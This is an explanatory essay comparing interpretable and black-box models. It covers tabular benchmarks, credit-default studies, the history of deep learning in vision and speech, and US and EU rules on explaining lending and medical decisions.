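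Prior Labs has a financial interest in these results. Anyone can download the model for research and evaluation, but companies have to pay to use it in production. The company keeps secret how its most accurate version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, works, which makes that version a black box in both of Rudin's senses. Five of TabArena's seven authors are listed as contributors to TabPFN-3.5, as is Léo Grinsztajn, first author of the 2022 study in which trees beat deep learning.

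Erickson and colleagues disclosed their links to the company in 2025, and they publish their code and results so others can check them. Baesens and colleagues declare no competing interests and ran their benchmark with different software, and they also found the previous version, TabPFN-3, to be the most accurate model. Erickson and colleagues' links to the company are therefore a weak reason to doubt TabPFN's accuracy, but a better reason to look closely at which kinds of data their benchmark includes.

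### Predicting next year's borrowers

TabArena splits each dataset at random, so the test rows come from the same period and places as the training rows. But lenders have to predict how future applicants will behave, and a hospital may want to use a model trained on another hospital's patients. Erickson and colleagues deliberately left out datasets that need a different kind of split. Of the datasets that met all their other criteria, 51 suited a random split and 68 didn't.

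BeyondArena, a newer benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, includes such data. Some of its test sets come from a later period than the training data, and others come from a group missing from the training data, such as a new country or hospital. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall on BeyondArena, but ordinary neural networks that have been tuned and ensembled are still more accurate on the temporal, grouped and very large datasets. On temporal and grouped tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals. For some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs also gave its model each row's group, a slight departure from the benchmark's usual procedure.

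These results show that a 93 percent win rate on random splits is a poor guide to how much a lender would gain on next year's applicants. They don't directly help interpretable models, because the networks that beat TabPFN-3.5 are also black boxes.

### Loan defaults as a test of the noise theory

Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods for predicting loan default on 14 datasets. Default is a noisy outcome, so Rudin would expect complex models to gain little. TabPFN-3, run with its default settings, had the highest mean AUC, 0.764. CatBoost, which was tuned, was the best of the conventional methods at 0.750.

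The difference was small but fairly consistent. TabPFN-3 had the highest AUC of any method on 25 of the 70 test sets (five for each dataset), and CatBoost on only four. But two other foundation models, the original TabPFN and Mitra, were among the least accurate methods for predicting default.

Two further experiments included logistic regression, the main interpretable model in the study. They used only large datasets, with at least 30,000 loans each, and no tuning. In one, Baesens and colleagues varied the number of loans. In the other, they removed defaulters to make default rarer. These are some of the mean AUCs:

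| Data | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans (nine datasets) | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default (six datasets) | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of borrowers default (same six) | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

The comparison between CatBoost and logistic regression fits the theory well. With only 750 loans, CatBoost led by just 0.004, and when defaults were extremely rare, logistic regression was slightly more accurate. In both cases, the noisy table contained too little information to support a complicated model. With plenty of both loans and defaults, CatBoost led by 0.054. So noise alone doesn't make logistic regression as good as boosted trees; the table also has to be small or have few defaults.

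TabPFN-3 doesn't fit the theory. It had its largest leads over CatBoost where information was scarce, and with 750 loans it also beat logistic regression by 0.027. Its lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009 by 30,000 loans. Pretraining on other tables probably explains this pattern. The theory doesn't account for pretraining because it assumes that an analyst has only one table to learn from. Baesens and colleagues caution that they cut these small tables out of large ones, so the results may not apply fully to lenders with small portfolios.

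None of this shows how far behind a good interpretable model would be, because Baesens and colleagues didn't test an EBM or any other GAM. They write that newer interpretable algorithms, including GAMs, often give up little accuracy, but the studies they cite aren't all about credit. A GAM can fit curves that logistic regression misses, so it might close much of the 0.054 gap. For three datasets with more than 99 features, they also replaced the original columns with mathematical combinations of them. Rudin's claim doesn't cover such combinations, because nobody could interpret a model built on them.

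### Too few predicted defaults

TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers well, but its predicted default risks were too low in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points against an average default rate of 22.1 percent. A lender with 10,000 such loans would have expected about 2,070 defaults but had 2,210.

CatBoost's predictions were too high by 1.27 points on average, though the direction varied between datasets. Logistic regression was off by 0.08 points. These errors matter to a bank that uses the predictions to decide how much money to set aside for losses, but not to a lender who only needs to rank applicants. Baesens and colleagues note that standard methods can correct the predictions afterwards, but say researchers still need to test how well such corrections work when defaults are few or economic conditions change.

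### Attempts to close the gap

Using an interpretable model only on the cases it handles well can reduce the loss of accuracy. A small decision tree can classify the easy cases and pass the others to a black box. Suppose that four fifths of cases are easy, and that both models get about 90 percent of those right. On the hard cases, the tree is right 60 percent of the time and the black box 65 percent. Overall, the tree alone would be right 84 percent of the time, and the black box alone 85 percent. The combination would also be right 85 percent of the time, and would give four applicants in five a decision they could follow. But the hard cases are likely to be the borderline ones, where applicants have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

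XNNTab, a method from 2025, tries to make the neural network itself readable. It trains a network on the table, breaks the network's internal signals into simpler features, and gives each feature a description that people can understand. It then combines these features to make the final prediction. Its developers report that it beats other interpretable models and roughly matches ordinary neural networks. How interpretable it is depends on whether the descriptions are accurate, which is harder to check than a curve showing how age affects a prediction.

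Pretraining can also produce interpretable models. GAMformer, from 2024, is a network pretrained on artificial tables, like TabPFN, but it outputs a set of GAM curves instead of finished predictions. A doctor could inspect and correct those curves without understanding the network that produced them. Its developers report that it is about as accurate as other leading GAMs, so it has not yet brought TabPFN's gains in accuracy to interpretable models.

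### The version of the claim that survives

Benchmark results refute the strongest version of the equal-accuracy claim, that a well-built interpretable model loses no accuracy on tabular data. EBMs are usually less accurate than tuned boosted trees, which are now usually less accurate than the best foundation models. Logistic regression matches black boxes mainly on small tables or when there are very few positive cases, and even then it matches only those trained on that table alone.

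A weaker version is still plausible. On noisy outcomes with meaningful features, an EBM probably has an AUC within 0.01 or 0.02 of good boosted trees. The TabArena averages suggest a gap of about 0.013, and Selbæk and Hammer's GAM scored 0.017 below their black boxes. On loan defaults, TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost by another 0.014, so an EBM may trail the best black box by about 0.03 in total. That estimate combines different datasets and models, so the obvious next experiment is to run a tuned EBM on the 14 loan datasets.

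There is even less evidence for the accuracy of small rule lists and whole-number scorecards, because none of these large benchmarks compares them with modern black boxes. The evidence still comes from individual datasets, such as the Florida arrests and the home equity loans, and mostly from comparisons with older methods.

Rudin's claim that neural networks "can't" make progress on noisy problems was reasonable when deep networks were losing to boosted trees, but the loan results now count against it. The progress so far is small and has come from pretraining, which her theory doesn't cover. Her practical advice to try an interpretable model first holds up better, since an analyst who fits both kinds of model can measure the gap on their own data. If the gap is 0.05, as it was for logistic regression on the larger loan datasets, the analyst should try a better interpretable model before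 giving up interpretability.

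## Why deep learning won in vision and language

Neural networks decisively outperformed earlier models on tasks where the input is pixels, sound or text. Nobody could write down good features for such inputs, and the models that neural networks replaced there weren't readable either, so these results don't show that neural networks beat interpretable models everywhere. On tabular data, neural networks trailed boosted trees for years and have only recently taken a small lead.

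### The turning points

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers labeled by hand. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest on part of it, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture and was counted wrong only if none was correct.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet contest with a neural network with 60 million adjustable weights, which they describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its error rate was 16.4 percent and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The winning result came from averaging the predictions of five networks. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent, still eight points lower than the runner-up's.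 The often-quoted figure of 15.3 percent is for an entry that also used extra training images.

The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used features designed by hand. Its program took measurements all over the picture, summarised them in long lists of numbers called Fisher vectors, and passed these to linear classifiers. A linear classifier is interpretable only if people understand its inputs, and nobody can say what an entry in a Fisher vector means for a picture of a chair.

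These are the winning error rates, from the organisers' history and, for the last two years, from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026):

| Year | Winning error rate | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4% | Deep network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep network |
| 2015 | 3.57% | Deep network |
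| 2017 | 2.25% | Deep network |

A trained person gets about 5 percent wrong on the same task. The organisers ended this part of the contest after 2017 because so little was left to improve.

Speech recognition had changed a year before vision. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported that a deep network cut the share of words transcribed wrongly in recorded phone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* (2011) describes the network, which had up to nine hidden layers and learned from more than 300 hours of speech. *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Seide, 2013) put the reduction in errors at over 40 percent, up from a third, and called it "arguably the largest gain" from any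 single technique in the field.

Seide worked for Microsoft and was describing his own method, but other groups found the same thing. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), written on behalf of four research groups, reports that deep networks beat the older method, the Gaussian mixture model, on a variety of tests, "sometimes by a large margin". That model described each speech sound as a blend of bell-shaped distributions over acoustic measurements, and was about as hard to interpret as a Fisher vector.

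Machine translation followed in 2016, when Google began using a neural network in place of a system that assembled translations from stored phrases. Google's researchers reported that the network made about 60 percent fewer errors on simple, isolated sentences, as rated by people. Of these fields, only translation had once commonly used readable systems, built from hand-written dictionaries and grammar rules. Statistical systems had mostly replaced them years before neural networks arrived.

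### How a network learns its features

A picture with only two pixels, each dark (0) or light (1), shows why the usual interpretable models fail on photographs. Suppose we want to detect an edge, meaning that one pixel is dark and the other light. A GAM gives each pixel its own curve and adds up the values, which are a₀ or a₁ for the left pixel and b₀ or b₁ for the right.

scores with an edge: a₀ + b₁ and a₁ + b₀

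scores without an edge: a₀ + b₀ and a₁ + b₁

Each line adds up to the same total, so the pictures with an edge have the same average score as those without, and no choice of curves can score both edge pictures above both of the others. An EBM could solve this with a term for the pair of pixels. But the 2012 network took in 150,528 numbers per picture (224 × 224 pixels in three colors), which form about 11 billion pairs, and recognizing a chair depends on far more than two pixels at a time.

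A convolutional network, the kind that won in 2012, first applies filters, which are small grids of weights, at regular positions across the picture. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor. On a row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, it outputs 0, 0.7 and 0, which shows where the edge is. If the edge moves, the 0.7 moves with it. The next layer applies filters to these outputs, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners, and later layers can respond to larger shapes.

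The weights start as random numbers. For each batch of pictures, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the error depends on each weight, and the training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After about 90 passes through the images, the first layer of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network had filters for edges at various angles and for patches of color, although nobody had programmed it to detect either.

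The network's last hidden layer turns each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers. Pictures of elephants in different poses get similar lists, even though their pixels have little in common. The final step is a form of logistic regression that uses these numbers to choose among 1,000 categories. Logistic regression is one of the simplest interpretable models, but the network is still a black box because nobody knows what the features mean. A loan officer can follow a logistic regression on missed payments only because she knows what a missed payment is.

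Tables have no spatial patterns for filters to detect. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) points out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas the arrangement of pixels in an image matters. In addition, someone has usually already designed a table's features. For example, a column for missed payments summarises years of transactions, and a bank chose it because it predicts default.

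### Why more data and computation kept helping

Researchers had trained networks with several layers since the 1980s, mostly with disappointing results. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that these networks needed far more labeled data and computation than anyone had then. In 2012 they trained their own network for five to six days on two graphics cards, and predicted that faster cards and bigger datasets would be enough to improve its results.

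Later research on language models put numbers on this. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error changes with its size, data or computation. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, roughly follows

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computation used in training and k is a constant. The model and its dataset have to grow along with C. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent. A hundred times as much lowers it by 21 percent. The gains are expensive, but they were predictable enough for companies to plan around. Later versions of the formula add a constant for the part of the next word that no model can predict.

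The scaling law has been observed, not proven, and it describes average loss rather than success at any particular task. Scale plausibly helps more with language and images than with loan records because text and images contain an enormous number of patterns, many of them rare. A larger model trained on more examples keeps finding new ones, while a model trained on a lender's 23 columns runs out much sooner. The lender also can't collect more records than it has past borrowers, whereas a company can collect text and photographs from across the internet.

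### Three explanations of why black boxes spread

Accuracy on images doesn't explain why courts use secret scores or why banks use boosted trees. There are three common explanations for the spread of black boxes, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where black boxes should spread | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: they are much more accurate | Images, speech and text | Black boxes spreading without a lead in accuracy |
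| Convenience: they are easier to build | Anywhere with standard software and few specialist modelers | Black boxes failing to spread where they are easy to build |
| Incentive: people profit from secrecy, or were taught that accuracy requires a black box | Where companies sell predictions that buyers can't easily check | Experts switching to black boxes against their training and beliefs |

### Capability

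Computer vision's switch to deep learning is strong evidence that deep networks were more capable. In 2013, a year after a deep network first won the ImageNet competition, the vast majority of entries were deep networks. Most vision researchers had believed that a vision system needed careful design by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that, around the time they won, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Researchers changed their minds even though their training and professional interests favored the older approach, and the obvious reason is that the winning network beat its closest rival by ten percentage points.

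Krizhevsky and colleagues published their code, so secrecy can't explain the switch either. Publication made their work easier to copy, and 24 teams entered the ImageNet competition in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. The field probably switched because deep networks performed better, and convenience helps explain the speed.

None of the contest's leading entries was interpretable, so the results couldn't show how far behind an interpretable model would have been. No interpretable competitor came close, partly because hardly anybody tried to build one. But such a model would have needed readable features for photographs, and the people with the most experience designing features had just lost by ten points.

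### Convenience

To build an interpretable model for a new field, someone who knows the field has to decide what "interpretable" should mean there. A team with a neural network can skip this step and use much the same software for X-rays, speech and birdsong. Rudin adds that the common software packages offered little for interpretable models.

Neural networks also suit modern hardware. Seet and colleagues explain that a chip's power consumption rises with at least the cube of its clock speed, so doubling the speed takes at least eight times the power and may overheat the chip. Manufacturers therefore built chips that do many calculations at once. A neural network consists mostly of multiplications that can run in parallel, while each test in a decision tree depends on the result of the previous one. Seet and colleagues think decision trees would be much more common if parallel chips didn't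 exist.

Deep networks did not take over tabular data, even though the same chips, software and graduates were available, because boosted trees were more accurate there. This is probably the best case for separating capability from convenience as explanations for deep learning's success in vision and language, and it favors capability.

Convenience explains the popularity of boosted trees better than capability does. Secrecy doesn't explain why a bank would use them internally, because it isn't selling the predictions and has no formula to protect. Boosted trees have only a small lead over a good interpretable model on noisy tables, but an analyst can get that lead from free software in an afternoon. The interpretable alternative used to take much more work. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are interpretable, now come as free software too, so if convenience is what matters, they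 should be gaining ground on boosted trees.

A neural network that learns its own features can learn ones an expert would have rejected. Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. A radiologist designing features by hand would be unlikely to choose that word. The shortcut could raise the network's accuracy on images from the same hospitals but fail elsewhere, so some of a black box's measured lead may disappear when somebody uses it in a new place.

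### Incentive

Rudin argues that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers used an interpretable model instead. COMPAS requires an expensive licence, but Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from the three-rule list that matched it, since anyone can copy it. She regards this as a major obstacle that only policy can remove.

Rudin also argues that secrecy lets a company profit from a model without being responsible for its errors. If a typing error in a long questionnaire keeps somebody in prison for years, the company that sold the resulting score loses nothing. So it has little reason to make its model simple enough to check. She compares this with the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

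Another of Rudin's examples is BreezoMeter, a company whose secret model Google used to report air quality during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as good while other models showed that it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The US government's free air quality index would have been reliable. One failure doesn't establish how accurate the models are over time, but it shows that a large company can choose a secret model when a well-tested public one is available. Rudin concedes that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been required to publish it.

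Companies sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a published formula. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to game, because people raise their score by becoming better risks. This is convincing for a credit score that rewards paying on time, but less convincing for spam filters and fraud detection, where criminals who know the rules can easily change their behavior without becoming more honest.

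COMPAS spread without any known advantage in accuracy, so it is the clearest evidence that capability alone doesn't explain which models get adopted. Both convenience and commercial incentives may have helped it, because COMPAS is part of software that American courts already use, whereas a court that wanted the three rules would have to find someone to install them and check them on local records. American courts have also adopted the Public Safety Assessment, the transparent nine-factor score. A charitable foundation developed it, so nobody needed to profit from keeping it secret. This suggests that transparent models can compete in courts when somebody else pays for them, which supports Rudin's view that money is the obstacle.

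The other parts of Rudin's account, training and belief, better explain why black boxes stayed popular than why they won. She writes that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable modeling, and that belief in a trade-off leads many of them not to try. In vision, those habits formed after 2012, because deep networks had won. They could still have done harm in work on tabular data, where researchers applied a lesson learned from images. The organisers of the FICO challenge, for instance, seem to have assumed that credit data needed a black box.

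### Jobs that nobody built a model for

All three explanations assume that somebody chooses a model for a defined task. But a language model can also do tasks that nobody had in mind when training it. Suppose a loan applicant sends a letter in Portuguese explaining that she missed two payments while in hospital. A language model can translate the letter, summarise it, check whether the dates match her payment record and draft a reply. To do the same with interpretable models, the bank would need a separate dataset, set of features and definition of interpretability for each step. If it had 200 such tasks and each took six weeks, one analyst would need 23 years to do the work. The bank would never start, so its choice for these tasks is between a black box and no model.

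This generality comes from learning features that can be reused on other tasks, whereas a rule about prior arrests can't be reused for pneumonia. An early example came in 2012, when Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network on 15 million images in 22,000 categories and then briefly retrained it for the contest's 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 16.6 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for a network trained only on the contest images. The first network also had an extra layer, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that features learned for one task helped with another.

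Without a model, a person usually does the job, so the black box has to be compared with a clerk, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. The clerk can be questioned and held responsible, which matters when the output is a decision. This matters less for a translation or a summary, since a Portuguese speaker can check the result against the letter without knowing how the model produced it. A bank could also use a language model to answer one narrow question, such as whether the applicant mentions an illness, and enter the answer in an ordinary scorecard. How the model reached its answer would be opaque, but anyone could see how many points the answer was worth.

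Because language models are general-purpose, commercial incentives are a weaker explanation for their success. Many developers let anyone download their models, and people use them even though no one is selling a secret formula. Most of these downloadable models are black boxes only because they are too complicated for people to follow.

### Whether more investment would have narrowed the gap

If belief in a trade-off discouraged researchers from trying to build accurate interpretable models, some of the gap may be due to neglect. The evidence for this is good for tabular data. In the pneumonia study, for example, a newer kind of interpretable model matched boosted trees. Rudin reports that algorithms now find accurate small decision trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

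The history of neural networks also gives this view some support. For decades, many researchers wrongly concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train, because they lacked enough data and computing power. Interpretable methods for images could be similarly underestimated now. Rudin describes neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of known birds, and says they came close to the accuracy of the ordinary networks they were built from. She says they are harder to train because nobody has yet developed the kind of training tricks that ordinary networks have. But these models start from a deep network's learned features, so they support adding constraints to deep learning rather than abandoning it.

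Hand-designed features received sustained investment, but the results were poor. On the test images from the 2010 contest, the best entry had an error rate of 28.2 percent. Two more years of work on such features, by a research community that mostly believed in them, lowered the error rate to 25.7 percent. A deep network built by three people then reached 17.0 percent on the same images.

Seet and colleagues, who want more interpretable AI, imagine a decision tree that could use a complicated function at each split but would be penalized for combining many features. They conclude that finding good splits would take so much computation that the tree probably couldn't compete with deep networks on most practical problems, at least on current hardware. They propose building different hardware, with less communication between its parts and more complicated calculations within each part. They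 think it would be "naive" to expect companies to give up performance for interpretability alone, and hope that lower energy use would persuade them.

That proposal is mostly untested, and language has no equivalent of the bird classifier that works without a large neural network. The argument that interpretable models lag because they were neglected is therefore strong for tabular data, where the remaining gap is small, but weak for text, where the gap is largest.

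## Which models lenders and hospitals use, and what the law asks of them

Interpretable models are still common in lending and medicine, though black boxes are now used too. American and European law mostly requires lenders to explain their decisions, and makers of medical devices to show that their products are safe and effective. Both can usually do so with a black box, so the law gives interpretable models little protection.

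### What lenders use

Baesens and colleagues say that linear and logistic models remain important reference models for regulators and the industry, but that lenders who want the most accurate credit scores usually turn to boosted trees, often with a post-hoc explanation method such as SHAP. This is the judgement of thirteen specialists, twelve of them at universities, rather than a count of the models banks use.

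Logistic regression also has advantages that AUC doesn't measure. International banking rules let some banks use their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital they must hold, but a supervisor has to approve the model first. A bank with an approved logistic regression would need approval again to replace it with boosted trees. The capital calculation also depends more on the size of the predicted risks than on the order of the borrowers. In the credit benchmark, logistic regression's average predicted risk was closer to the true default rate than CatBoost's or TabPFN-3's.

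So a bank could keep using logistic regression out of habit, because of the rules, or because it works better for this task. Knowing that a bank still uses it doesn't tell us which reason matters most.

### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give specific reasons and to give the principal ones.

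ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows how accurate the stated reason for a refusal must be. A bank had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score, a stable job and enough income, because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" or "immigration status" as the reason. The journal said no, because neither was the actual reason, and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead.

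Regulation B also doesn't let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. An invented notice for a home equity applicant might read:

> We cannot approve your application for a home equity line of credit. Our principal reasons are a serious delinquency on your credit record in the past year and high balances on your revolving accounts compared with their limits. We used a report from a credit bureau. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot tell you why we made it. You can get a free copy of the report if you ask the bureau within 60 days.

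A real notice would also include the bureau's name and address, any credit score the lender used, and a statement about the federal law against discrimination.

With a scorecard, the lender can find the reasons by subtraction. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison between the applicant's points on each factor and the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Here is an invented example:

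| Factor | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent late payments | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Use of available credit | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| Age of credit file | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| Income | 40 | 34 | none |

The two largest shortfalls are the late payments and the credit use, so these go in the notice. The commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants, which could produce different reasons, as Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation showed.

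Boosted trees don't assign points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed. SHAP can do this, but another method might rank the factors differently. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that lenders who use machine learning still have to explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately. It discusses how they can check whether an explanation technique is reliable for a particular use.

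The duty to give reasons makes a scorecard cheaper to use than boosted trees, since the lender doesn't have to validate a separate explanation method. But it doesn't rule out boosted trees. A large lender can spread the cost of validation over millions of applications, so even a small gain in accuracy could justify the expense.

### The withdrawn circulars

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, wrote in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that companies must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. The CFPB said a lender cannot avoid this duty by claiming that its model is too complicated for anyone to identify the reasons.

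The CFPB closed another loophole a year later. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, and a lender might tick the closest one. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that lenders can't rely on the checklist if its reasons don't accurately and specifically describe why they refused. For example, if a model marks an applicant down because of the shops she uses, the lender can't tick a box about her income just because the form has no box for shopping. In *Circular 2023-03*, the CFPB explained that the checklist is enough only when the reasons on it are specific and are the principal ones.

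The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in its summary of the notice that the agency didn't dispute the content of any of the documents.

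The withdrawal left the duty in place, because the circulars only interpreted the act and Regulation B. The ABA Banking Journal's answer about the mortgage, published more than a year later in July 2026, relies directly on the regulation. A lender that can't identify its reasons would still be breaking the law. It is probably less likely to face consequences, though, because the CFPB also announced that it was cutting enforcement back to what the law strictly requires. States and other federal agencies can still enforce parts of consumer law.

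In April 2026, the CFPB also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Under that test, a lender could be liable for discrimination if a neutral-looking criterion put a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended this. The new rule covers neutral criteria only if the lender designed or applied them as proxies, intending to treat groups differently.

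This could make it harder to challenge a black box. An investigator can measure unequal effects with only the model's decisions and the applicants' groups, but showing that somebody meant a criterion to stand in for race requires knowing which criteria the model uses and why the lender chose them. A scorecard lists its criteria, but in boosted trees a proxy could arise from a combination of features that nobody deliberately selected, and the new rule might not cover it. The change isn't settled, however. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) lists two court challenges to it and a new Illinois law that applies an effects standard to credit decisions.

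### What bank supervisors ask

American supervisors also want banks to manage the risk that their models are wrong. From 2011, the main guidance was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The new guidance covers how banks develop, test, validate and monitor their models. Validation has to examine whether a model's design makes sense as well as whether its predictions came true. Checking the design is much easier with an interpretable model. A validator can look at a GAM's curve for missed payments and see whether the predicted risk rises with each missed payment. With boosted trees, the validator would have to run the model on many applications with different numbers of missed payments, and could still overlook a combination of features that reverses the pattern.

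But the guidance doesn't tell banks to prefer interpretable models, and it isn't binding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also cancelled its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

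The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners called *Super Intelligence*, after the US government's new term for AI. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that the framework has four risk levels, with instant credit decisions in the highest, and that, like the guidance, it sets no binding standards.

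According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a system's risk level may depend on its consequences, its autonomy and the amount of human oversight, rather than on its technical sophistication. A system therefore wouldn't necessarily be rated riskier just because nobody can follow its reasoning. But Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an earlier report in which the OCC listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI.

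The framework's standard for human review may matter more. PYMNTS reports that an employee who just clicks "approve" doesn't count as oversight, and that reviewers need the skills, information and authority to reject what the AI proposes. A loan officer who sees only a recommendation and a score would have trouble meeting that standard, because she couldn't tell a sound refusal from a mistaken one.

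Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework doesn't protect borrowers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that an AI model could reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every AI-assisted refusal and independent audits of lending models. Under these demands, a bank could still use a black box if it could explain each refusal and pass the audit.

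### Point scores and cleared devices

Doctors use point scores throughout medicine, and Rudin writes that physicians have developed hundreds. CHADS₂, the stroke score described earlier, has six points and requires only basic arithmetic, so a doctor can use it without software, a licence or a connection to the hospital's records. Doctors would keep using such scores for these reasons even if a black box were somewhat more accurate.

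Black boxes dominate medical imaging. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list passed 1,000 entries in late 2024 and has grown since. Most of the devices are for imaging, which fits the history of computer vision, where no readable model came close to deep networks. A hospital that wants software to look for bleeding in brain scans can't use a scorecard instead, unless a person first reads each scan and records the findings.

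Most of these devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This means that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. For software that reads scans, the evidence typically includes a test of how well its results match experts' readings or confirmed diagnoses, but nobody has to be able to follow how the network reached those results.

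Clearance also requires weaker evidence than the clinical trials that justify drugs such as lithium, because a test on stored scans doesn't show whether patients do better. The FDA accepts measured performance in place of interpretability, but often without the patient trials that some defenders of black boxes have in mind.

American law gives interpretable software one advantage. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. Among other conditions, doctors must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it, and the software must not analyse medical images.

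A program that calculates a stroke score from a patient's age and medical history could plausibly meet these conditions, but a neural network that gave a similar recommendation from the same information, without a basis the doctor could review, would not. This is a rare case where developers gain a legal advantage by making a model's reasoning available, though the advantage doesn't extend to imaging software, where black boxes are strongest.

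### Europe's right to an explanation

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

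Rudin objected that these rules required only an explanation, and didn't make clear whether it had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. If it didn't, a company could comply by giving an explanation that had little to do with how its model worked.

The EU's Court of Justice answered part of this objection in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

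The word "actually" seems to rule out an explanation that names features the model didn't use. Because the explanation must also be intelligible, a bank couldn't comply by printing all its boosted trees. A scorecard would meet both requirements with little extra work. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how different personal data would have changed the result, and a lender can do that with any model.

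Such an account is called a counterfactual explanation. In one of Rudin's examples, a lender tells an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. To check this, the lender changes the debt figure and runs the model again. Unlike a SHAP value, the result shows exactly how much a particular change would have helped.

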